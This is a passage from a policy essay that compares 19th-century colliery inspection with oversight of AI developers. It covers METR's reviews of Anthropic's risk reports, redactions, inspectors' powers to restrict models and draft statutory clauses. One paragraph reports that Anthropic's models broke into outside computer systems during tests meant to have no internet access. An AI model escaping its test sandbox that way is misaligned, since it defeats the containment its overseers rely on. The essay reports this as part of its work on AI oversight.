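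If the rate of the 1850s had continued, about 540 more people would have died in each of 1871 and 1872. Measured against the 1850s, inspection, equipment, education and every other change could together have prevented at most that many deaths a year. Inspection, through the rules, probably accounts for a substantial share of the reduction, but we can't tell from the figures how large a share. An AI regulator could learn more about a new rule's effect by applying it to some developers or models before others and comparing the results, at least for failures common enough to count.

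### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of the dangers its models might pose. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, and automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI. METR, the non-profit that evaluates frontier models without charging developers, reviewed both subjects in the autumn of 2026, but had very different access for each.

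The October review of misalignment relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

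For its November assessment, METR sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

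This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

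The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

| | Mines inspector, 1850 Act | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any colliery, above and below ground | Anthropic's internal risk report | Eleven weeks at the company, with interviews and internal data |
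| Company's control over what the public read | None | Could veto or redact the review | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |
| If the company ignored a warning | Report to the Home Secretary | Publish, if Anthropic allowed it | Publish what Anthropic had not redacted |

METR could not require changes, but it had some influence. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines the two had discussed. Preparing for METR's scrutiny also helped Anthropic find a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models broke into outside computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. While gathering records for METR in August, its staff noticed a set the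 search had missed, which contained a fourth. They then searched 481 million records and found nothing as serious.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests METR's work had some effect, but does not prove it.

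### Publication as a sanction

Mines inspectors named dangerous collieries in their published reports. Dickinson's report for 1851 recorded that Bignall Hill had no artificial ventilation when an explosion killed three men, and that the airways at Heys, where six died, were impassable. But Dunn admitted in 1854 that few colliery managers read such reports. Households buying coal had little reason to read them, and the miners who most needed the information often could not read.

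Politicians did read published warnings about mine safety, but they usually acted only after a disaster. In 1850 J. K. Blackwell, soon to become one of the first four inspectors, published a warning that every coal mine needed two separate shafts. Parliament did not act on it until after January 1862, when a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft at Hartley Colliery and 204 people died. It made second shafts compulsory that August. Blackwell's warning gave Parliament a remedy it could adopt quickly, but twelve years had passed since he published it.

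An AI company is more exposed to bad publicity because its customers, investors and employees can read a report on the day it appears. News of METR's November finding spread within hours through an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). However, readers could not check most of the evidence for the finding.

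This matters because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Anthropic also had a fair reason for the redactions, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. A regulator could resolve this by letting a second group of experts examine the full evidence in confidence and publish whether they agreed with METR.

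An outsider who sees both versions of a report can also tell the public when the difference between them matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's statements in August. The public version of its report put the research speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

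Publication is least effective when a company expects to lose more by fixing a problem than by admitting it. The owners of Cymmer had Mackworth's warnings for four years, and publishing a report would not by itself have improved the pit's ventilation.

### Who can order an AI system restricted

British health and safety inspectors now have the power the 1852 committee wanted. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury can ban it immediately. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the ban stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. The Act's application to AI is uncertain, including whether an inspector could use section 22 against a chatbot.

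In the EU, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act, and can fine a developer that does not comply. National authorities can order companies to withdraw dangerous AI products. Data protection authorities have similar powers over personal data. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks while it made changes.

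Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives an inspector the power to stop a model. An American official who wanted a dangerous model withdrawn quickly would probably have to persuade the company or a court.

An order can also be too broad. At Anthropic's revenue of about $185 million a day, suspending everything it sells for a week would cost about $1.3 billion. SB 53 treats damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, so such an order could cost more than the disaster it prevented, in money alone. Suspending one feature that earned 1 per cent of revenue would cost $13 million, which would be worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion loss that week were above 1.3 per cent. The comparison leaves out deaths, and a company's revenue is only a rough guide to everyone else's losses from a suspension. But the difference in cost shows why an inspector needs to be able to restrict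 a single feature, customer group or training run.

Four more subsections of the specimen clause would cover dangers, orders and reports:

> (24) An inspector who finds a danger must notify the developer in writing and set a date for removing it. The developer must explain in writing what it has done by that date, and an inspector must check the result.

> (25) An inspector who reasonably believes that a model, product or training run poses an imminent risk of serious harm may order the developer to stop or restrict it at once, but only as far as the danger requires. The developer may choose how to remove the danger. It may appeal to a judge, who must hear the case within three days. The order stays in force until the hearing and lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

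> (26) The regulator must publish each inspection report within 60 days. A developer may ask it to withhold trade secrets or security details, but the regulator decides. The report must state what kind of evidence is missing and whether any finding depends on it.

> (27) An inspector's advice, approval or silence does not reduce the developer's responsibility for harm.

Inspectors could use subsection (25) only for imminent dangers, so most of their work would fall under subsection (24). A developer that missed the deadline in a notice would face the daily penalties in subsection (22), just as colliery owners faced daily penalties from 1855. The hardest cases would be dangers that are serious but not imminent, such as weak protection for a model's weights. The developer might need months to replace a security system, and someone could steal the weights in that time. The inspector could shorten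 the deadline but would have to judge how long a delay was safe, because no legal wording could specify that.
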